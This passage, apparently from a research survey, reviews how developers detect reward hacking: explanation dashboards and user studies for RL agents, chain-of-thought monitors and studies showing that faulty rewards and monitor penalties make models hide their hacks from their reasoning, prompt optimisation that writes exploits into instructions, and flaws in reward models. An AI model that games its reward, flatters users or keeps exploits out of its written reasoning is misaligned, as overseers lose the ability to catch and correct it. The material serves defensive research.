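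In Feit and colleagues' example, the agent has already learned for about 22,500 steps. The site is running ten servers and adding optional content to 10 percent of its requests. Traffic jumps briefly, falls back, and then rises to a higher level and stays there. By the fifth step the agent has removed two servers, and by the seventh it has turned optional content off completely. It then makes no changes until after step 13, when it adds a server. The rewards for satisfaction and cost settle at better levels, while the reward for revenue falls.

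The dashboard shows the agent's trade-offs. From step 2 to step 13, the revenue estimates favoured adding a server, while in the second half of the example the cost estimates repeatedly favoured removing one. At step 13, the agent chose to do nothing, with adding a server a close second. Satisfaction contributed most to that choice but would not have been enough without the small contribution from cost. An owner who would rather keep the revenue can see that the decision was close and which weight to reconsider.

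The 0.1 penalty for each change has no bar of its own, but it lowers all three terms. From step 7 to step 13, all three improved partly because the agent was doing nothing. In a close decision, some of the effect shown under satisfaction or cost may come from this penalty.

### How well engineers read the dashboard

Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE on 54 software engineers, using a 21-step excerpt from the same scenario. The engineers read an introduction and then answered eight multiple-choice questions about why the website was in a certain state, why the agent had taken one action instead of another, and which goal an action served.

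On average, participants answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 21 percent expected from random answers. A third of them got all eight right. They did worst on questions about why the agent chose one action over another, getting 72 percent right. They averaged 77 seconds per question, so the dashboard is quick enough for practical use. It does take some learning, since only 22 of the 54 participants correctly answered all the control questions about the introduction. Those 22 averaged 82 percent on the tasks. Students and researchers made up 82 percent of the participants, and people working in industry made up 11 percent. The researchers found no significant difference between groups with different jobs or degrees, but they note that conclusions about particular types of engineer would require a larger study.

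The study did not test whether XRL-DINE helps people find a faulty reward, since the researchers planted none in the tasks. They also withheld the reward formula so that participants would have to rely on the dashboard. A participant could have answered every question correctly even if the agent's reward left out something vital.

The study also had no group that worked without the tool. Metzger and colleagues argue that this comparison would have been unfair because people without XRL-DINE could only have guessed. That is a good reason for some of the questions, such as which action the revenue term favoured at step 13, because only the agent's own estimates can show this. But if an answer can be found only on the dashboard, getting it right mainly shows that people can read the dashboard.

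Common sense could help with other questions. An engineer who sees a website turn off its recommendations during a rush might well guess that this protects response times. People without the tool could therefore have scored above 21 percent, so the 55-point gap doesn't show how much XRL-DINE contributed. A fairer comparison would give everyone the ordinary logs and the reward formula, give half of them the dashboard as well, and ask everyone to find a planted fault.

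### Reward bars against a control group

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparison of explanation tools with 124 people who had no AI training. They studied an agent in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose which of four objects to attack. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group also saw bars for six reward terms, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and the control group saw only the game and the score.

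When participants described at the end how the agent made decisions, only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group. The explanations helped less with predicting the agent's decisions. For four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without help, so they were clearly not just guessing. For three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst, apparently because its members had too much to take in.

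The bars did help a few people find a fault, though it was in the agent's value estimates rather than the reward. The estimates included large penalties for harming its own side, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never attacked its own side if it had another option. It had learned those estimates while exploring, when random actions sometimes hit friends. Eight participants noticed that the agent had no reason to expect these penalties. All eight had seen the bars, and they were about one in eight of those who had. Nobody had asked them to look for faults.

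*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also used a control group, randomly assigning 70 people to work with or without explanations as they tried to find what in the surroundings had led an agent to act wrongly. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants searched for the event that made a simulated driver switch to a second policy, which in some tasks tried to hit other cars. That behavior is obviously faulty once someone sees it, whereas a website that turns off recommendations to save money looks normal.

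### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

Recognising a misspecified reward means working out what the agent is really pursuing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts these make edible, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost points until it died.

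The researchers then showed 100 people an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Every participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The last two columns of the table combine the answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident |
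|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Rewards that the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Only the video worked for every goal. People shown the saliency map did no better than guessing, yet they were confident in almost half of their answers. When the agent was trying to die, they most often thought it was trying to eat dots. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not track their accuracy. A developer's feeling that they understand an agent is therefore poor evidence that its reward is sound. Survey results like those for XRL-DINE, where 64 percent of responses about usefulness were positive, are also poor evidence of this.

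The chart of expected rewards is the closest of the four to reward decomposition. With it, people correctly identified the goal of the agent that was trying to die 50.5 percent of the time, because that was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other goals, their accuracy was close to chance. People evidently can't tell what an agent is rewarded for from seeing how much reward it expects.

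XRL-DINE labels each bar with its goal, so engineers only have to read the name. This may explain much of the difference between 76 percent and the scores for Ms. Pacman. The participants also differed, because Towers and colleagues recruited members of the public, who typically spent 14 minutes on the whole survey. Some found the instructions confusing, and the researchers would explain the methods better and add attention checks if they ran it again. But they point out that two earlier studies, which also used agents trained on different rewards, found low accuracy and high confidence too.

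### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a situation, similar to the real one, in which the agent would have acted differently. If the agent moved eight bikes to a station, the counterfactual might be the same morning with more bikes already there, in which case the agent would have moved none. This requires only the ability to see what the agent would do, whereas reward bars require access to its value estimates.

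The EARL library contains four methods for producing counterfactuals. One trains a neural network on past records to turn a situation into a similar one in which the agent would choose a different action. The others search through situations that the agent could reach, or could have reached had it acted differently earlier. Gajcin and colleagues compared the four methods on 100 decisions by their bike-sharing agent, which observes 38 measurements of the system.

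| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Measurements changed | Possible in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on records | Over half a day | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| Full search from the present | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| Faster search from the present | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| Search from an altered past | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

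An impossible counterfactual might show a station with more bikes than it can hold. All four methods found an explanation for 99 percent of the decisions.

These metrics describe the explanations themselves, and Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how useful the explanations are to users. One reason to doubt their usefulness is that even the method that changed the fewest measurements altered about 12 of the 38 at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. The metrics also don't depend on the reward. This agent's reward barely penalizes moving a bike, and a counterfactual could score well on every metric without revealing this to a developer.

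A study of Space Invaders gives better evidence that counterfactuals can expose faults. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people with no AI training had to say which of two agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues review this work in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) and report that the success rate was 57 percent without counterfactuals and 90 percent with them. Guessing would give 50 percent.

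In the examples in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), counterfactuals for a flawed agent of this kind leave the ship where it is, even when they lead to the opposite action, while those for a normal agent sometimes move it. The unmoved ship is a clue to the planted flaw, which was in what the agent could see. A missing reward term might leave a similar clue. If counterfactuals for the bike-sharing agent never involved riders failing to return a bike, a developer might suspect that the agent ignored failed returns. However, the developer would have to think of looking for this, and other measurements often change along with failed returns, which would make the clue harder to spot.

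### What reward bars cannot display

Reward decomposition can't show a website's owner that the reward leaves out something they care about, and better charts won't change that. Suppose two owners run identical websites with the same reward, but one also cares whether the site works for people with old phones, which the reward doesn't measure. Both owners see the same bars, because the estimates depend only on the reward terms and the agent's experience.

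A mismeasured term has a bar, but its label describes what the designer meant to measure. The flaws already found in two published rewards make it possible to work out what a developer would see in each case:

| Flaw | Example | What the bars would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | A bike shortage costs as much as moving 10,000 bikes | A cost bar too small to affect most decisions |
| Missing term | No penalty when a rider can't return a bike | Nothing |
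| Mismeasured term | SWIM counts revenue from visitors it never serves | A normal-looking revenue bar |

The bars show only the first flaw. The same would be true of the Frogger agent, whose bar for drowning would be much larger than its bar for lily pads. Feedback that never reaches the learner, such as Composer's discarded examples, can't affect the bars either.

When an action is obviously strange, the bars can still lead a developer to the faulty measurement. In the highway-merging experiment by Pan and colleagues, cars stopped on the ramp because this raised average speed. A developer who saw a stationary car next to a large positive bar for speed would probably ask how stopping could raise speed, and find the answer quickly. But someone has to notice the strange behaviour first, and XRL-DINE may not help with that, because it marks an interaction as important only when the agent passes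 over a term's preferred action. If an exploit is the best action for every term in the reward, XRL-DINE does not mark it.

Developers could also monitor outcomes using the formula that MacGlashan and colleagues proved. Because each weight is separate from its estimate, a developer could add a term for an outcome and give it a weight of zero. The learner would then estimate how an action affects that outcome but ignore the estimate when choosing. The bike-sharing operator could monitor failed returns this way, and a website operator could monitor how many requests time out. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) pursue a related idea in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, which explains an action through the outcomes the agent can expect at each future step. They found that this helps people understand what the reward consists of and adjust it.

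A zero-weight term is particularly useful for outcomes that a team can measure but doesn't yet know how to weigh. Someone still has to think of the outcome and be able to measure it, so the term wouldn't help the owner who has no data on old phones.

A robot can also ask people for what its reward lacks. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study with a real robot arm that had learned a flawed reward from demonstrations. In one condition, the robot acted out what it had learned and then asked for new demonstrations, which left people to work out the problem themselves. In the other, it explained which features it needed help with. This directs people's attention well if the right feature is already on the robot's list, but the robot can't name a feature that isn't on it.

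### Learners without action values

XRL-DINE works only for learners that choose by comparing action values, which excludes some of the learners best suited to a changing live system. Policy-based methods, such as the policy gradient method that trains Cursor's Tab, may have no action values to display. Metzger and colleagues note that policy-based learners cope better when conditions change, for instance when an operator replaces its servers with slower ones. A value-based learner usually explores less as it learns, so engineers would have to notice the change and make it explore more again.

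The restriction is less strict than it sounds, because many policy-based learners are actor-critic methods, which train a second network, the critic, to estimate values and guide the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how to split the critic's estimates by reward term. Once they corrected some problems that the splitting caused, their method performed about as well as the undivided version across eight simulated tasks. But they warn that the link between estimates and decisions is weaker in methods that improve the policy using the rewards it received. A team could train separate estimates alongside such a policy, but the bars would then show the estimator's predictions, which may not explain why the policy acts as it does.

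### A planned test with faulty rewards

Rachum and colleagues have designed a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would test how well explanation tools help repair faulty agents. An AI coding agent would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation tool, and the score would be how well the agent performs after the repair. Some of the planned faults involve reward hacking. In one, a traffic-light agent keeps switching its signals, which raises the number of cars passing per second while the queues get longer.

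The design includes the comparison that the XRL-DINE study lacked. In one condition the coding agent gets no explanation tool, only the source code, the agent's parameters and the simulator. In another it gets a plain description of the fault, to show how much a perfect explanation would help. Rachum and colleagues have published the plan but no results, and they accept that what helps a language model may not help a person. The coding agent also starts with the information that something is broken, which the operator of a live system with rising rewards would not have.

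## Reading a language model's reasoning and instructions for signs of gaming

A controller like the one attached to SWIM produces only actions and numbers, so its developers need charts to interpret it. Language models can follow written instructions, and many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers can read both the instructions and the reasoning. They can also examine a model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes as it runs, and the reward model or preference data behind its score.

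The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For a system that learns from its users, the hardest test of a monitoring method is whether it would expose an exploit nobody thought to look for. Cursor presumably didn't expect Composer to break its own tool calls, so a check for known tricks would have missed this exploit.

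### Written reasoning

Developers usually give the reasoning to a second language model, the monitor, which looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but that researchers worry it may stop working if training changes. Developers can describe what the user wanted and ask the monitor whether the reasoning is aimed at something else, so the monitor doesn't need a list of exploits.

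Reading a model's reasoning reveals an exploit only if the model writes it down. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, cite this work as evidence that written reasoning often leaves out what decided the answer. They also explain that simple exploits are more likely to go unmentioned. A model makes one pass through its network for each token it produces, so an exploit simple enough to carry out in a single pass doesn't have to appear in the reasoning, whereas a complicated exploit in a coding task usually takes several written steps.

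Many of the exploits that runtime feedback has produced are simple, such as flattering a user, saying goodbye or asking an unnecessary question. These take no planning, so monitors are likely to miss them more often than the elaborate workarounds that Composer 2.5 found in simulated tasks.

It is also hard to know how much a monitor misses. AISI tested a monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, which can't include exploits that nobody has found. It treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

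### Three deliberately faulty rewards

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether a faulty reward is enough to make reasoning uninformative. They trained one copy of a model on a reward that matched the task and another on a reward that contradicted it. They did this for three tasks and three open models.

| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the faulty reward favours | How often the trained model hacked |
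|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Scores for two answers that people liked equally | The answer by Gemini over the one by Claude | 93–100% |
| Coding | A correct program | Passing some tests and failing at least one | 59–67% |

The monitor received the task and the reasoning, but not the final answer. On average, it flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

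This is partly because policy gradient training makes every part of a well-rewarded attempt more likely, including its reasoning. The reward doesn't require the reasoning to match the answer, so if a model plans a short answer but writes a long one and earns the reward, training reinforces the misleading plan too.

A more capable monitor helped only slightly, and in the judging task it caught no more hacks than a weaker one. Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt, which is closer to live use, where people rarely state everything they want. The reasoning became less revealing for two of the three models. The third became easier to monitor because it listed the many topics it planned to cover, which suggested a long answer.

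Counting words would have caught every hack in the writing task, but only because the researchers knew what to count.

### Working out what the reward favours

Yan and Hewitt's remedy starts from the rewards:

1. Every ten training steps, save the model's answers to 50 fixed prompts, along with their rewards.
2. Pick the five prompts with the most varied rewards, show the answers to a language model, and ask it for eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours.
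3. Add each description to an untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Train a new copy of the model, with the description in half of the prompts.

The fourth step teaches the model to write about the reward. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, four with the description and four without. The four with it mention the reward and earn 1, while the other four don't mention the reward and earn 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the first four more likely and the others less likely. The update treats all eight attempts as if none had the description, so the model learns to mention the reward without being prompted. If all eight had included the description, both successful and failed attempts would have mentioned the reward, and training would not have favoured mentioning it.

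After this training, the monitor caught 85 percent of hacks on average. It also raised false alarms, so Yan and Hewitt multiply the share of attempts it flagged from models trained on the faulty reward by the share it left alone from models trained on the correct one. A perfect monitor would score 1, and flagging attempts at random half the time would score 0.25. These are the averages for the three models:

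| Task | Ordinary training | Training with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.17 | 0.82 |

In the judging task, the monitor therefore did little better than chance on this measure. This was partly because the method also produced a description of the correct reward, which favoured near-equal scores regardless of quality. Models trained on the correct reward then reasoned in those terms, and the monitor wrongly flagged this as hacking.

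Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to exposing an unforeseen exploit, because nobody tells the language model what to look for. A developer could also stop after the third step and read the description. According to the description for the judging task, the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality", which would alarm a developer who wanted a fair judge.

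A live reward would be harder to assess because it tends to match the goal in most cases. Composer's reward might be described as favouring edits that stay in the codebase, which sounds fine. The method also relies on recorded rewards. Cursor discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so a description based on the remaining examples would probably not have mentioned broken calls.

### Penalising what the monitor finds

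Yan and Hewitt cite several studies, including one by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, which found that penalizing a model during training for the hacks that a monitor detects can make its reasoning harder to monitor. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the exploit or by no longer writing about it.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the grader could see the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

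Given these figures, a monitor's count could be misleading. If hacks also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126, the number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted only those would think hacking had fallen by 10 percent.

Grading the reasoning does not always do this much damage. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the models could be monitored. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

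Training may also make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the answer, meaning how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model is not learning to evade one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, which the researchers had first made less monitorable in different ways.

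Reasoning can determine an answer without making the exploit obvious. Yan and Hewitt gave untrained models the reasoning of models that had learned to exceed the word limit. Reasoning that only listed many topics led to overlong answers nearly as often as reasoning that stated the aim openly. Mutual information could be high in both cases, although a reader could learn what the reward favours only from reasoning that stated the aim.

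Monitorability may also decline without any mistake in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that predict text better tend to need less written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what it contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in its pre-release tests of models. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster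 than AISI anticipated.

### Putting what the model learns into its instructions

Biddulph and Carroll change the model's instructions instead of its weights, so they don't have to rely on its reasoning. They use a method called GEPA, which gives a model initial instructions and runs it on ten tasks. A second, more capable model reads the instructions, answers and rewards, and proposes new instructions. If these raise the average reward on the same ten tasks, GEPA tests them on a larger set and adds them to a pool of candidates for further revision. Any strategy the search finds should then appear in the instructions.

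They tested this in three environments:

- **Hinted exam questions.** Half of the questions contain a hint to a wrong answer, such as a black square next to it. The reward goes to the hinted answer if there is one, and otherwise to the correct answer.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about delusional ideas. The model earns its reward by agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically and by answering sceptical users sensibly.
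- **Word chains.** The model links two words through common phrases and has to list possible flaws in its own answer. The grader reads this self-criticism, so admitting a flaw can lower the score.

With the black-square hint, the best prompt included the line "Ignore the content of the question entirely if this symbol is present." The model followed the hint every time. Its proxy reward was 0.89, while its true reward, which counts only correct answers, was 0.39. The gap of 0.5 comes from the half of the questions on which the hint led the model to a wrong answer.

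Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model with reinforcement learning. Among versions that hacked often, the optimised prompts described the exploit more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The difference was greatest for word chains, where the reasoning almost never mentioned avoiding self-criticism. It was less certain for sycophancy because the result depended on the judge model. For the RL models that hacked most, one judge found the exploit in 45 percent of hacking cases, but the researchers estimate that another would have found it in about 75 percent.

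Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as searching for a prompt did. However, in two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. A prompt can hold only a limited amount of information, and the model doesn't always follow it.

### Deleting the exploit

A written strategy is also easy to edit. The researchers had another language model delete the hacking instructions and keep the useful ones. This lowered the proxy reward, reduced hacking and raised the true reward. They did not have to retrain the model or change the reward. This is useful when the reward comes from users, because the developer can't edit their preferences.

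They told the editing model which exploit to remove. In a further test, they gave it only a general definition of reward hacking. This worked about as well for the exam questions and sycophancy, but not for word chains:

| Word-chain prompts | Share of answers that hacked | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47% | 0.39 |
| After editing for the known exploit | 25% | 0.49 |
| After editing for hacking in general | 43% | 0.41 |

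The editing model did not identify an instruction to leave out criticism as a problem, because it had no information that every user had asked for criticism. A person reading the prompt would need the same information to recognize the problem. Reading the prompts is at least manageable, since the researchers could cut them to less than half their length while keeping the description of the exploit and at least 95 percent of the reward.

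The method can reveal an exploit that nobody has named, but only if the search finds it. The models proposing instructions seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking, so in most experiments the researchers asked them to look for it, without naming a particular exploit. Without this request, only one search for sycophancy and one for word chains produced prompts that led to hacking more than 60 percent of the time. The word-chain prompts described the exploit clearly enough to account for only 32 percent of the hacks, whereas the figure was 93 percent for comparable prompts from searches that had asked for exploits. These figures may overstate how often an uninformed reader would recognise an exploit, because the judge that produced them knew which one to look for.

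An optimised prompt may also not mention bad behaviour that the model already shows. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions were, so the optimised prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism. Similarly, if a chatbot already flatters people as much as the reward favours, its optimised prompt may not mention flattery.

Some prompts caused hacking indirectly, such as by showing the behaviour without stating a rule. The shop that adds its most shared posts to a model's prompt has this problem. Its owner could read the whole prompt without finding any instruction to write nastier posts.

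### What a reward model favours

Developers can also look for exploits in the reward before training a model on it. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one containing a specific flaw, covering 13 kinds of flaw in five categories. For the legal and compliance questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model added the flaws while keeping the length and structure similar.

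Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs. The table shows how often the worst and best models in each category chose the good answer. Choosing at random would give 50 percent.

| Category | The flawed answer... | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | cites fake or unsupported authority | 55% | 90% |
| Reasoning | leaves out or reverses a necessary step | 66% | 89% |
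| Sycophancy | agrees too readily or drops needed caveats | 63% | 86% |
| Off-topic | answers a related but different question | 47% | 92% |
| Style | hides mistakes behind polished writing | 72% | 88% |

Overall, the reward models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs, but some did far worse on particular flaws. When the flawed answer had dropped its caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21 percent of the time. A chatbot trained on that model would probably learn to sound overconfident.

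Liu and colleagues then used the reward models' activations to correct them. Each model turns an answer into a list of numbers, h, and calculates the reward as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. For each flaw, the researchers averaged the difference in h between the flawed and the good answer over the pairs where the model had scored the flawed answer higher. This average gives a direction associated with the flaw, and they reduced the component of w along it.

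Suppose h has only two numbers, one for accuracy and one for confident tone, and w is (1, 2). An accurate answer with caveats has h = (1, 0) and scores 1, while the same answer without caveats has h = (1, 1) and scores 3. Removing the weight on tone changes w to (1, 0), and both answers score 1. Subtracting 1.25 times that weight changes w to (1, −0.5), so the answer with caveats still scores 1 but the one without scores 0.5. A correction slightly larger than full removal can therefore work better. The researchers chose the size of the correction on separate examples, and it was larger than full removal for every reward model.

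On the flaws it targeted, the correction made the reward models prefer the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often. It scored 13.7 points higher than the better of two retraining methods. On a separate benchmark of chat, code, maths and safety, the average score rose by 2.4 points, but one model's maths score fell from 36 to 29 percent.

This approach can show that a reward is faulty before it has influenced any model. But it can only find known kinds of flaws, because both the test pairs and the directions come from examples of them. The same limitation applies to probes (small classifiers that detect a behaviour in a model's activations) when they learn from labelled examples of that behaviour.

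Checking the preference data itself could be more open-ended. With Meta's Love reactions, a developer could rank words by how often answers containing them received a heart, and see "bye" near the top without having suspected goodbyes. Someone would still have to work out which words were a problem, since many on the list would be harmless. The list would also be much less likely to reveal an exploit that depends on the context, such as encouraging only gullible users.

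### Applying these methods to live feedback

None of the experiments described here involved reading the reasoning or instructions of a model trained on live feedback. Yan and Hewitt wrote their own rewards, Biddulph and Carroll simulated their users, and Liu and colleagues tested finished reward models. Meta's researchers had real user data, in the form of hearts, but they studied the reward and the model's answers.

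Prompt optimisation would be difficult to run directly on sparse ratings. GEPA compares average rewards on ten tasks at a time, and only about one in a thousand Meta AI answers receives a heart, so about one batch in a hundred would contain one. A developer could instead use a reward model to predict the hearts. The search might then find exploits that work on the reward model, which are the ones a chatbot trained on that model could learn, but it would miss exploits that work only on real users.

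Developers could also use the search to interpret a model they have trained. Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA the answers and rewards of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and GEPA wrote instructions meant to achieve similar results. Including these answers and rewards significantly raised the reward of the prompts for word chains, but adding the trained model's reasoning did not significantly raise it further. A company with a live product already has a record of its model's answers, so it could try this without experimenting on more users if it can score new answers offline.

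Monitoring written reasoning is easier to add to a live product because it uses whatever reasoning the model already produces. But a feature like Tab has to suggest edits while someone is typing, which leaves the model little time to write any. Even in slower products, developers can't rely on the reasoning to reveal a simple exploit. Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking avoids this problem because it compares what models do, regardless of what their reasoning contains.

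## Tests before release and monitoring in operation

A team can also judge a learner by its results, without explaining how it decides. A new version usually meets five safeguards, in this order:

| Safeguard | What the team does | What it needs besides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Runs the version on saved tasks | Tasks that would trigger the exploit, and a way to grade them |
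| A/B test | Gives the version to random users | An outcome that training doesn't reward |
| Staged release | Raises the share of users in steps | Enough cases and time at each step for harm to show |
| Live monitoring | Watches the version in use | A trusted policy, or examples of gaming, to compare it with |
| Rollback | Restores an older version | Evidence that the older version was better |

Most of these needs come down to an independent measure of the goal, such as expert judgements of a random sample of results.

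### Offline evaluation

Offline evaluation puts no users at risk, but it finds only the failures that its tasks cover. GPT-4o's April 2025 update passed partly because no release test measured sycophancy. Offline tests can also miss rare failures. If a version makes no mistakes on 1,000 tasks, the team can be 95 percent confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar tasks.

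A test is also less informative once the learner trains on it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that writes benchmarks and revises them to lower the scores of two models. The agent could easily do this by writing impossible tasks, so the researchers had a language model reject invalid benchmarks and also tested outside models whose scores the agent never saw. In one run, the benchmark with the lowest score so far failed the feasibility check, so the agent went back to an earlier one. The final benchmark passed every check and was also hard for an outside model, which scored 39 out of 100.

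A company could likewise have experts grade a set of sessions and keep those grades out of the reward. But if it chose among hundreds of versions of the system by their scores on that set, it would start optimising for those scores too.

### An A/B test scored on the reward

An A/B test shows how a version affects real users, but if the team scores the test on the reward signal, a version that games the signal wins. In the made-up Composer example, breaking tool calls on hard tasks raised the success rate on recorded tasks but lowered it across all tasks combined. A team that counted only recorded tasks would pick the worse version, and testing on more users would only make the team more confident in that choice.

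Kohavi (2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug gave some Bing users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, presumably because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. Using either metric as a reward for a learning system would have reinforced worse results.

According to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience when it scores tests, including how often people come back. In one test described on Bing's blog, extra links in ads raised revenue but made the user measures worse, so the feature failed a criterion that required higher revenue without such harm. But the user measures have to suit the product. Return visits suit a search engine because people come back when it finds things for them, but they may return to a chatbot because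 it flatters them. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI tested in 2025 brought people back more often.

The risk grows with the number of versions a team tries. If a version's proxy score is its true quality plus a gap, choosing the highest score favors both high quality and a large gap. When the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, half of the winner's lead over the average version comes from higher quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme gaps are more common than extreme quality, a higher proxy score goes with lower quality among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a less harmful case, in which the correlation between score and quality disappears but quality keeps rising. A team can't tell from proxy scores which case it is in.

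*PROXIMA* (2026) suggests checking a proxy separately in different groups of users, because a proxy that works on average may give the wrong signal in some groups. This could reveal a chatbot that encourages only gullible users, if someone measures how those users fare. The paper also notes that the usual methods for ending a test early assume that the monitored measure is the true outcome. A team that stops as soon as its reward has clearly risen may stop before any slower harm appears.

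### Counting rare harm

An A/B test may not detect an increase in a rare harm, even with a perfect measure of that harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is seriously harmed under the old version, the new version doubles that rate, and each arm has 50,000 users. The team should expect about 5 cases under the old version and 10 under the new one.

If the versions were equally safe and 15 people came to harm, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would happen by chance about 30 percent of the time. If the new version actually doubled the harm, a standard test at the 5 percent level would detect the increase only about a quarter of the time, and there is a 12 percent chance that the new version would show no more cases than the old one.

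| Increase in harm | Users needed per arm to detect it 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| Doubling | About 235,000 |
| 20 percent | About 4.3 million |

These figures assume that the team learns of every case. If it hears of only one in ten, it needs ten times as many users. In a talk, Dmitriev (2016) said that between 100,000 and several million users, and sometimes tens of millions, see each version in a Bing test. Bing's larger tests could therefore detect a doubling, but most products have far fewer users.

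### Staged release

Staged release limits the number of people a bad version can harm. It can also detect harm more efficiently than an A/B test with small arms, because everyone still on the old version can serve as the comparison. Suppose a team gives a new version of a product to a random 1 percent of its 10 million users. At the old rate of harm, which the team knows fairly precisely from the other 99 percent, it would expect 10 cases among those 100,000 people. If it halts the release at 16 or more cases, it will detect a doubling of the rate about 84 percent of the time and stop a version no more harmful than the old one about 5 percent of the time. The doubling would cause about 10 extra cases at this stage, compared with 1,000 in a full release.

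A stage must last 30 days to catch a bug that takes 30 days to appear, but a learner like Composer goes through many updates in that time. Fast learners therefore need a comparison that lasts longer than one version. Dmitriev describes how Bing kept 10 percent of users out of its experiments and changed the group once a year. A company with a fast learner could keep such a group on a fixed version. This would reveal the combined effect of many updates whose individual effects are too small to show up in tests, but the group would miss a year of improvements.

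### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Live monitoring has to detect harmful behaviour without access to the true reward. Pan and colleagues turned this into an anomaly detection task using their traffic and COVID simulations. They trained policies of different sizes, and one of the researchers labelled each as acceptable or problematic based on its true return. They left out ambiguous cases. The detector is given one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and has to identify the problematic policies among the rest.

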